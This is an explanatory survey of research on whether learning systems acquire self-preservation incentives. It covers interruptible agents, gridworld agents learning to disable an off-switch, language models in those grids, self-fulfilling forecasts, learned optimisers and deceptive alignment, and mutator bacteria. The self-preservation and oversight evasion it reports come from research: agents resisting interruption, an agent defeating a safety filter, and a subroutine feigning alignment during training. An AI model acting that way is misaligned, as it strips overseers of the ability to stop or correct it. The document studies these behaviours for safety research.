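The prediction about Rainbow came from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). The paper begins with a robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which earns it nothing. An attempt to fetch a box therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, so the robot has reason to stay indoors. Nobody wanted to teach it this, but the interventions have become part of the task it is learning.

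Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff, and then returns to its own policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as it would if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

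"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Its update uses the value of the best next action, even when the operator makes the agent take a different one, so interruptions do not bias what it learns. Sarsa lacks this property because its update uses the next action the agent actually takes, including any the operator forces.

The counterexample for Sarsa has two states, which can be pictured as rooms. The agent receives a reward of 0.9 per step for staying where it is. It can instead move to the other room for a reward of 1 and continue to receive 1 per step there, but an operator in that room interrupts it at least half the time, and an interrupted step gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Moving would be worth 2 without the operator, but the interruptions reduce this to at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns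 to stay in the first room, where the operator never interrupts it, even though it does not represent the operator.

Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimates using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the operator has made the agent do something else. Its estimates converge to the same values as Q-learning's.

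The proofs hold only in the limit of unlimited training, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. If the operator always stopped the robot at the warehouse door, it could never learn the value of carrying boxes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of interruption rise only slowly towards certainty. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can also be made safe, and whether a similar approach works for scheduled interruptions. For example, a robot that is switched off at two every morning should not resist, but it would be useful if it first put down what it was carrying.

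"Safely Interruptible Agents" also considers a far more capable agent, an idealised planner that no real computer could run and that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The paper proves that this agent can be made safely interruptible too, in a slightly weaker sense, and offers it as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The result shows that intelligence alone does not force an agent to resist. But this agent accepts interruption because its designers built it to learn what would be best without interruptions, so the result gives no reason to expect the same of an agent built without this aim.

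### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this approach to many more kinds of interference. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the agent's policy selects an action and the environment responds to it. Langlois and Everitt insert a step in between, written

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which is the probability that the agent executes action *a* in situation *s* when its policy is π. If nothing interferes, this is just the probability that the policy gives to *a*. An operator's override, a worn motor and a flask of whisky all make the two probabilities differ. The interference may even depend on the policy as a whole, as it would if a supervisor inspected the agent's network before letting it act.

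The paper then examines what several kinds of algorithm learn under such interference. Proposition 1 covers algorithms that try out whole policies and keep the changes that raise the total reward. An evolution strategy, for example, repeatedly varies a policy at random and moves towards the better variants. The total reward includes every effect of the interference, so the policy with the highest expected total is by definition the best one under that interference.

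Proposition 2 covers Q-learning, which updates its estimates using the reward, the new situation and the best estimate available there. None of these depends on how the interference will affect the agent's next choice. The estimates must therefore satisfy the same equations as in an environment without interference, and the solution is the same. Although the proof takes one line, Langlois and Everitt regard this as one of their more significant results.

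Sarsa can be adapted in two ways because "the next action" has become ambiguous. One version, Virtual Sarsa, uses an action drawn from the agent's policy, as Safe-Sarsa does. By Proposition 3, it reaches the same solution as Q-learning. Like Q-learning's equations, its equations leave out the interference, and a policy that always picks the best action according to its own correctly calculated values is optimal in the environment without interference.

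Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the agent executes. By Proposition 4, its estimates are the true values of actions when the interference continues from the next step onwards. The agent therefore accounts for future interference, but it still chooses its present action as if it were certain to execute it.

This difference matters because an agent could get around interference in two ways. It could move to a situation where the interference is weaker, for instance by pressing a button that disables an off-switch. It could also choose a different action in its current situation so that the interference produces a better result. An algorithm that compares total rewards can learn both. Empirical Sarsa can learn only to change its situation, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have no incentive to do either.

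An experiment with a single choice and no later steps separates these cases. The agent has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the interference tends to execute the actions that the agent's policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to choose the action worth 1 every time, so the interference mostly executed the other two, and the average reward was −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst action with a probability of 65% and the best with a probability of 2%, and its average reward was 0.55.

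Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In an example by Langlois and Everitt, one action is worth 2, another is worth −2, and a third gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same choice. The interference replaces the third action with the second, but only if the policy picks the third with probability 1. As long as that probability is below 1, the third action is worth at least 2.8, more than either alternative. Once the policy always picks it, its value drops to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, which makes the first action better.

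### Four algorithms in the two grids

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in the grids by Leike and colleagues, with 15 training runs per grid, each 100 million steps long. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so each run contains at least a million episodes. They recorded whether the trained agent, at its first real choice, was more likely to move towards the button or the whisky than away from it.

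| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the agent executes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None, since it compares total rewards | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both grids. The algorithms that left the off-switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored all interference, while those that protected themselves from the whisky also protected themselves from the operator. These algorithms treat the off-switch and the whisky alike, though the two look very different to a person, because both make the executed action differ from the chosen one.

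Langlois and Everitt simplified the whisky grid to make learning easier. Their version has only eight squares. Random moves reduce the reward less in such a small space, so they made the random moves after drinking tend to lead away from the gold. The agent's table needs at most 64 numbers, one for each of the four moves from each of the eight squares, with or without whisky. That is enough for Empirical Sarsa to learn to protect itself from damage, even though such a table does not appear to contain a model of the agent's code.

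The results in the off-switch grid were less clear. The update that Langlois and Everitt used elsewhere gives each new experience less weight than the last, and it was extremely slow to carry the effect of an interruption back to earlier squares, so they used a fixed learning rate of 0.1 for this grid. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa then switched back and forth between strategies, and its average tendency to press the button rose at the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt think is probably an artefact of the fixed rate. An algorithm's behaviour in the limit may therefore not predict well what it does after a finite amount of training.

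They also ran a test with simulated oversight, in which the algorithms again differed in whether and how they adapted to supervision.

Langlois and Everitt conclude that reinforcement learning does not always lead to reward-maximising behaviour, although people sometimes assume that it does, citing Omohundro. In the off-switch grid, pressing the button earns far more reward, yet Q-learning has not learned to press it after a million episodes. We therefore cannot predict that training will make an agent resist interruption just because resisting would increase its reward.

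### Why "on-policy" does not predict the result

Leike and colleagues had explained their results by the standard distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy the agent is following, while an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. In their account, Sarsa avoids the whisky because it learns values that take the defects of its own behaviour into account, and Q-learning drinks it because it learns which actions would be best if it could follow the best policy.

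Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it evaluates actions drawn from the agent's current policy, but like Q-learning it drinks the whisky and does not disable the off-switch. The other on-policy algorithms do not all behave alike either. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy behave the same way in the two grids, but they learned opposite policies in the experiment with crossed wires.

One could argue that Virtual Sarsa is not on-policy, because the policy it evaluates is not the one the agent carries out. The label would then fit this case, but deciding this requires looking at which next action enters the update, which is what Langlois and Everitt say matters. Once one knows that, the label adds no information, and it does not distinguish Empirical Sarsa from the evolution strategy.

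Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing which move the program records. If it records the move the agent chose after drinking the whisky, rather than the random move it made, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment. It learns that moving forwards after drinking often fails, so it avoids the whisky. If the same program records the executed move during an interruption, it still ignores the off-switch. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the interference depends solely on the situation and the agent's choice in it, so it would not work with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

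The designer must also know in advance which changes are damage and which are legitimate control, because the algorithm cannot tell them apart. This is easy for whisky and an off-switch, though it would be harder for a software update that makes an agent slower but safer.

The choice of algorithm can also affect attempts to constrain an agent during training. In an experiment mentioned by Langlois and Everitt, Saunders and colleagues trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter. An agent trained with an algorithm that ignores interference would have had no incentive to do this, but it might have kept attempting the blocked actions forever.

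### Language models in the same grids

Two papers from 2026 put language models in control of the agent. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) showed four models each grid as text characters. The prompt identified the agent's character and the available moves, but did not explain the goal, the rewards or the other characters. The models chose one move at a time and could see their last four steps. None were trained in the grids for this test.

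In the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3 on the hidden safety score, close to the 42 earned by taking the direct route. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked onto the square and, when it could no longer move, concluded that it must have picked the item up. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −45.9, close to the −50 of an agent that wanders for all 50 permitted steps, so its score is little evidence of how it responds to off-switches.

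All four models scored well in the whisky grid, and Çağatan and Zhao describe it as nearly solved. However, GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, and the detour around the whisky earns 44, so the model must have drunk the whisky in some episodes. Drinking it without ill effects would earn 51, and doing so in about 55% of episodes would give the reported average. The whisky therefore seems not to have made the model's moves random, which is understandable because a language model that picks each move by reasoning has no exploration rate of the original kind. If so, the high score is not evidence that the model avoids self-damage.

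In Gallego's experiment, the whisky did harm the agent, because the environment replaced 90% of its moves with random ones after it drank. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a description of the grid that listed the whisky as an item worth 5 but omitted the random moves. Each model wrote a complete plan for an episode. After every three episodes, some versions of the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote their instructions for the next three, without any change to the model's parameters.

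Without this review, both models drank in all three final episodes and typically ended with a reward of about 1. With it, both learned to take the detour after one round, even when the reward was their only feedback. Sarsa needs many episodes to learn this, but a language model can do it in three because it can form a hypothesis about the flask and write it down.

In the off-switch grid, Sonnet took the twelve-step route over the button when it received only the reward. It also took this route in the versions with fixed instructions and no review, so it cannot have learned to do so from experience in the grid. Gallego then added a one-bit warning whenever the agent stepped on the button. Sonnet switched to the direct route, and its new instructions described the button as a hazard and the interruption square as safe. Gemini's results were too erratic to show much, since many of its episodes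 failed for other reasons. All these results come from three repetitions with three episodes in the final round, so the percentages could easily change.

These tests measure a different ability than the original grids do. A tabular agent can press the button only because its update rule has passed the reward lost to interruption back through the table. Sonnet may instead have read the description, predicted that the interruption would prevent it from reaching the goal and planned around it. That would be explicit consequentialism, which the ordinary argument for self-preservation would cover. A model might also recognise the grids, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2017. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the descriptions partly for this reason.

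A closer equivalent of the original experiments would train a language model's parameters in the off-switch grid and compare update rules. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but in four other grids. Their method, GRPO, compares the total rewards of several attempts and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. It belongs to the same broad family as A2C, which learned to press the button, and REINFORCE, an older algorithm. Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE in the experiment with crossed wires, where it behaved differently from all four algorithms they had analysed. They left the explanation to future work.

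## Predictors, imitators and short-sighted learners

The grid agents that learned to press the button did so because their training counted reward lost on later steps. A short-sighted learner, often called myopic, is trained only on the immediate result of each output. For example, a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature does not score better today if it will still be in use next year. Predictors of this kind therefore seem least likely to protect or alter themselves, as do imitators, which predict what a person would do next.

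This reasoning covers only the learner's own objective. Other processes may also adjust the learner, and its outputs may affect the data it later trains on.

### A short-sighted learner inside an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks could improve its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not act on it. They built very simple environments to test which training methods make a learner act on such an incentive.

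In one environment, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its present action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0, so its updates ignored every later reward. A short-sighted agent should defect, and cooperation counts as a failure because it gives up immediate reward to increase the agent's own future reward. Agents trained this way almost never cooperated.

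Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the learners from outside. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and ranks them at regular intervals. It replaces the parameters and settings of the bottom 20% with those of the top 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals, although their own objective had not changed.

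Suppose the outer loop ranks learners every ten steps, and one of two learners still cooperates while the other already defects. The ranking uses only their reward on the tenth step. That reward is affected by each learner's own ninth action, so the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns −0.5, and the outer loop replaces the defector with a copy of the cooperator. The inner training pushes both learners towards defection between rankings, but the ranking can undo this. Neither process looks ahead, yet all four conditions for implicit consequentialism hold: the learners vary, earlier cooperation raises later reward, the ranking depends on that reward, and copying preserves the result.

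Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the ranking favors cooperators because of a correlation between cooperating now and earning more. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so its reward tends to be higher. In a small example based on one of theirs, five agents cooperate and earn 0 each until one switches to defecting and earns 0.5. The outer loop copies the defector over a cooperator, and the copy also earns 0.5 on its first step. But soon both defectors face the effects of their own earlier defection and earn −0.5, and the outer loop replaces them with cooperators. To check their explanation, Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop instead, adding up the rewards over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only with intervals longer than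 one step.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. The learner forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 on the next step. Ordinary gradient descent kept the forecast low, while population-based training often raised it.

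It is unclear how much this matters for large systems. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that outer loops may select much more weakly than gradient descent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent had a single adjustable parameter and the largest population had 1,000 agents. A developer choosing between a few versions of a large network is also running an outer loop, but has far less variation to select from.

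### Failure without an outer loop

Q-learning sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop. The discount factor was again 0, so the agent only had to learn the average immediate reward for each action. If its previous action were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats whichever action it rates higher, so it mostly records rewards of −0.5 while it keeps defecting and 0 while it keeps cooperating. The two estimates can end up nearly equal, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This happened even in runs of 50,000 steps.

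Krueger and colleagues got this result only by giving the agent one artificial memory of being punished for defecting and setting its first state to "cooperated". Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, because the agent's own habits determine which rewards it samples. Because the start was arranged, the result doesn't show how often short-sighted learners fail.

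The proposed remedy is context swapping. Several learners rotate through several copies of the environment, so a learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This removes the advantage that led the outer loop to select cooperative learners. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings and kept the Q-learning runs from becoming mostly cooperative. But with ten agents and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

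Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. The simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners with and without population-based training, 20 times each. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. Learners trained this way caused less change than the others when their accuracy was below 60%, and more only when it was higher, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before this kind of selection has much to act on. Swapping failed, probably because the simulated audiences grew apart, so a swapped learner had to start predicting a different audience.

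The recommender changes its readers, whose clicks then change its parameters through further training. This is self-modification in the broad sense used here, even though the recommender does not edit its code.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of this loop. They call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative predictions are common and occur whenever a model's predictions concern people.

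Developers usually deal with such shifts by retraining on recent data. A simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues shows where that leads. The bank's model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts a default probability of ½ + θ for a certain class of borrower. The true probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ reflects the borrowers' circumstances and ε measures the influence of the forecast. Each round of retraining fits the model to the defaults that the last version produced:

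$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t.$$

If μ and ε are both 0.2 and the first forecast is 50%, the next forecasts are 70%, 74% and 74.8%. They settle at 75%, where θ equals μ/(1 − ε). Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. The forecast is correct once the bank has acted on it, so retraining does not change it.

A planner who knew about the influence and wanted only the smallest forecasting error would choose a different point. The expected squared error is

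$$\tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2,$$

which is lowest when θ equals μ/(1 − 2ε). The planner would forecast 83.3%, although only 76.7% of the borrowers would then default. This exaggerated forecast has an expected error of 0.183, against 0.188 for the honest one, because the extra defaults make the borrowers easier to predict. A planner who wanted the loans repaid would instead make the forecast as low as possible.

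Retraining misses the manipulative solution because each round takes the latest data as given. It can also miss much better solutions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points are close under certain conditions on the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the strength of the influence. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and cites a case in which retraining converges to the worst point available.

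A stable model preserves itself in a literal sense, because developers who retrain it on the same task with data from the same loop get the same parameters back. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that the data a stable predictor induces cannot refute its optimality. Stability does not stop developers from changing the task or deleting the model.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

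Some situations have several stable points. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If it announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a bank run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

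Putting a few announcements into this formula gives the following results:

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The first three forecasts are self-fulfilling. Repeated retraining from any starting forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and from any above 60% to 90%. The process is not aimed at either outcome. But a forecaster that could choose its announcement to minimise squared error would announce that a bank run was certain, which would be slightly wrong and would probably ruin the bank.

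The same problem arises beyond this example. Forecasters are usually graded with proper scoring rules, formulas that reward honest probabilities when the forecast does not affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecast does affect events, every strictly proper rule can fail, even if there is only one self-fulfilling forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, and excluding forecasts of complete certainty, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

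How developers select a trained predictor determines which of these forecasts it makes. Training on a fixed record of past bank runs does not reward a predictor for causing one. But suppose a newspaper group runs different versions in many cities and keeps those with the smallest error after publication. It would keep the version that always predicts a run, because that version has the best record. This selection process is an outer loop much like the one in Krueger's tests, and it works even if no version understands banks.

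*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to rule this out through "consequence-invariant" training, in which the real-world effects of a prediction have no influence on how training adjusts or selects the predictor. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of actions, but developers may not choose between saved versions of it by comparing their errors after deployment. If several self-fulfilling forecasts exist, a separate part of the system chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit.

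The proposal belongs to a line of work on "Scientist AI", systems meant to explain and predict without acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out that programme, already warned that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. It added that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among self-fulfilling predictions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) would avoid this choice by having the predictor report a set of probabilities. For the bank, an answer that treated all self-fulfilling values alike would have to include 10%, 60% and 90%, which would not help a depositor much.

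Other papers change how forecasts are scored. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a person who asks what would happen under each of several options and then picks one. A single forecaster gains by steering that person towards the most predictable option. If several forecasters compete for a fixed total score, a more predictable option gives none of them an advantage over the others, so the incentive to steer disappears. In a toy experiment, training with this method could also remove manipulative behaviour that a predictor had already learned.

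### Gradient descent and flat solutions

The pressure described so far comes through an outer loop, the outside world or the learner's own sampling habits. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) shows that gradient descent itself, even on a fixed dataset, favours solutions that tolerate small changes to their parameters.

In theory, a network could follow the slope of its loss continuously downhill. In practice, gradient descent takes steps of a finite size *h* (the learning rate) and slightly leaves that path each time. Barrett and Dherin calculate that it follows more closely the path it would take if the loss *E* were

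$$\tilde{E}(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\,\lVert \nabla E(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The added term is a quarter of the step size times the squared steepness of the loss. It therefore penalizes steep regions, and more so at larger step sizes, even though no programmer wrote the penalty.

One of their examples has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The model outputs *ab* and the correct output is 1, so the loss is (1 − *ab*)²/2. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly, but the first is flatter. If a disturbance adds 0.1 to *b*, the loss rises to 0.005 at the first setting and to 0.5 at the second.

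One step of gradient descent with step size *h* multiplies the imbalance *a*² − *b*² by 1 − *h*²(1 − *ab*)². Steps of moderate size therefore shrink the imbalance, which moves the parameters towards the balanced and flatter solution, while infinitely small steps would leave it unchanged. Starting from (3, 1), gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 ends near (2.79, 0.36), whereas infinitely small steps would lead to a point near (2.85, 0.35). The shift is small because the imbalance stops shrinking once the model fits the data.

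Barrett and Dherin found larger effects in networks that classify handwritten digits. Those trained with larger learning rates ended in flatter regions and kept more of their accuracy after random changes to their parameters. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to training on random batches of data, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends it to Adam, a widely used training method. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (Josz, 2026) proves that, under stated conditions, another variant of gradient descent, with slowly shrinking steps, tends towards flat solutions.

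This tendency towards flatness resembles survival of the flattest in Harris's model, where tolerance of copying errors spreads although it brings no immediate benefit. It is a weak kind of self-preservation, because flatness preserves the network's behaviour when its parameters are disturbed, but not the parameters themselves, and the network does nothing to bring it about. The penalty vanishes wherever the gradient of the loss is zero, and Barrett and Dherin point out that it does not help training escape from a poor local solution. A flat network also would not resist being trained for a new purpose, because it is flat only with respect to the old loss, and the new loss may be steep at the same point.

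### Whether a predictor could learn to plan

Training on a short-sighted objective might still produce a system that plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings. An optimiser searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it is not an optimiser, although its designer was. A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained network that runs such a search. Its objective may differ from the one developers trained it on.

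Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour learned optimisers, because training would otherwise have to prepare a response to every kind of case in advance. In their toy model, training has a total effort *P* to spend on *N* kinds of case. Building the ability to do an amount *x* of searching costs *f*(*x*), and training divides the remaining effort among the cases. The best amount of search maximises

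$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With two kinds of case, the best *x* is 1, and nearly all the effort goes into ready-made responses. With 100 kinds of case, the best *x* is 50, and search provides 50 of the 125 units of effort available in each case. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy with questionable assumptions, and the formula for *f*(*x*) is made up for this example, but it is plausible that a greater variety of cases favours more search.

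They give two other reasons that apply to predictors of human behaviour. First, a general search procedure can be a shorter program than a long list of responses, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. Second, a network that predicts people has to model their planning, and might reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. However, a penalty on running time would favour stored responses over search. A lookup table cannot be a learned optimiser, so the tabular agents in the off-switch and whisky grids were not doing any hidden planning.

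Yudkowsky made a more specific argument in 2008, which Cohen and Hutter reconstruct and reject in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The argument is that very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about next, and the subroutine that decides this must aim at an accurate prediction. By the instrumental convergence argument, the subroutine would then try to gain control over the world's resources. If the argument works, a system trained only to predict contains an ordinary consequentialist, with the usual reasons to protect itself.

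Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would have no reason to think its choices affect the world. It needs a model of what its choices do. In a narrow model, a choice affects only the computation that leads to the current prediction. In a wide model, it also affects a physical computer, which might influence things outside before the prediction is finished, perhaps through a hardware fault. Computers are built to prevent such effects, so the subroutine would never have observed one. The narrow model is simpler and explains everything the subroutine has observed, so Cohen and Hutter expect the subroutine to use it.

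Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model adds complexity even though a predictor of human behaviour must already know a great deal about Earth, including the computers on it. To compare choices, the subroutine must also be able to work out what would happen if it made a choice that it will not make, which requires an extra rule connecting its possible choices to the state of one particular machine. Their claim seems right, but nobody has measured how much complexity the rule adds, or how strongly real training penalises it.

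In 2023, Yudkowsky argued more briefly that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means contains the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it is dangerous. A planning subroutine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. If it works out which emails someone would send to order computer parts, the plan stays in memory, and something else would have to send the emails. The imitator runs the subroutine only to predict what the person would do, which gives it no reason to carry out the plan for its own ends.

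Cohen and Hutter adapt a further argument from Hubinger and colleagues that concerns self-preservation directly. Suppose a network contains a subroutine that has a long-term goal and knows it is in training. It would predict well during training so that gradient descent left its parameters alone, then pursue its goal after deployment. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and claim only that it could happen. Their examples, as Cohen and Hutter note, involve reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

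Cohen and Hutter doubt that the subroutine could protect itself. Some part of the network has to compute what a person would do, and during training the subroutine's only useful job is to let that answer through, which a fixed "yes" would do just as well. Training should therefore tend to replace the subroutine with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. The subroutine can't prevent this through its answers, because choosing between "yes" and "no" gives it almost no control over how gradient descent adjusts thousands of parameters.

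Cohen and Hutter concede that this last argument is not decisive and depends on the design of the network. The argument also has a gap if the subroutine always lets the answer through and its parameters can do nothing else useful. Changing those parameters slightly then has no effect on the loss, so the slope that gradient descent follows is close to zero and the subroutine would survive. The argument is stronger where spare parameters could improve the predictions, which is likely in a network that still makes many mistakes.

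Their overall case is also narrower than it may appear. They argue that an imitator that took control of the world would be imitating humans very poorly, because no human has ever done so. But people often try to avoid being killed, and an imitator that copied them might plead against being switched off. The pleading would be faithful prediction rather than strategy, but it could still influence whoever held the switch. The reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument assumes that the subroutine optimises only its current prediction. That assumption fits training on a fixed record of human behaviour better than it fits the newspaper group that keeps whichever version scores best after publication.

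Researchers have not settled whether prediction alone produces learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous ones, and that researchers would struggle to recognise one because nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser. Gallego tested language models that could write plans for crossing a grid, but their developers had trained them on more than prediction, so the results cannot show whether prediction alone is enough. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* still treats an emergent inner optimiser as a separate objection, because consequence-invariant training removes the reward for influencing the world but does not by itself determine what algorithm the predictor learns.

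## Evolution in living and digital populations

Bacteria do not plan, so foresight cannot explain why a population of them comes to change its genes more often or to protect them better. Natural selection is also Yudkowsky's example of implicit optimisation, and biologists have measured its effect on the parts of a genome that protect the genome.

The internal property in these experiments is usually the mutation rate, the number of copying errors per generation. Cells have genes for proteins that repair such errors. When one of these genes breaks, the cell changes its own code more often as it copies itself, which counts as self-modification in the broad sense used here. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a cell with faulty repair leaves more defective offspring. But beneficial changes also arise through mutation, so selection can raise or lower the rate.

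### Mutators in twelve lines of *E. coli*

The best-known measurements come from the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE). In it, the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues grow 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one strain, on limited glucose. According to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, the populations have adapted for more than 73,000 generations and are strictly asexual, so each cell inherits its whole genome from one parent.

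In 1997, Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Lenski reported that some of the populations had become mutators, which mutate about 100 times as fast as their ancestor. Sniegowski's lecture slides (2017) list three such populations, in which mutators arose after 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500 generations. By 50,000 generations, six populations had become mutators. Shaver and Sniegowski traced the cause in two of the first three to one stretch of a repair gene (*Spontaneously Arising mutL Mutators in Evolving Escherichia coli Populations*, 2003). The normal gene has three copies of a six-letter sequence there, and the mutators had a different number.

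A hundredfold increase in the mutation rate is only a small disadvantage because the ancestor makes very few errors. The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* puts the ancestor's rate at about 0.0005 mutations per genome per generation. A mutator's rate is therefore about 0.05, and about 95% of its offspring have no new mutation. Since only some mutations are harmful, the mutator's disadvantage is about 1% per generation.

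That is still enough to eliminate most mutators. New ones keep appearing, however, because a dozen or so large genes can each produce a mutator by breaking. At any time, mutators make up between 0.01% and 0.1% of a population. Each of them is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next mutation good enough to take over. If mutators are a fraction *f* of the population, the chance that one of them produces this winner is

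$$p = \frac{100f}{100f + (1-f)}.$$

| Share of mutators, *f* | Chance of producing the next winner, *p* |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

When a mutator wins, its descendants inherit both the useful mutation and the broken repair gene, which biologists call hitchhiking. If each winner has a 5% chance of being a mutator, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 successive winners will be. A single win shifts the odds in the mutators' favour, and normal cells can then hardly displace them as long as large improvements remain available.

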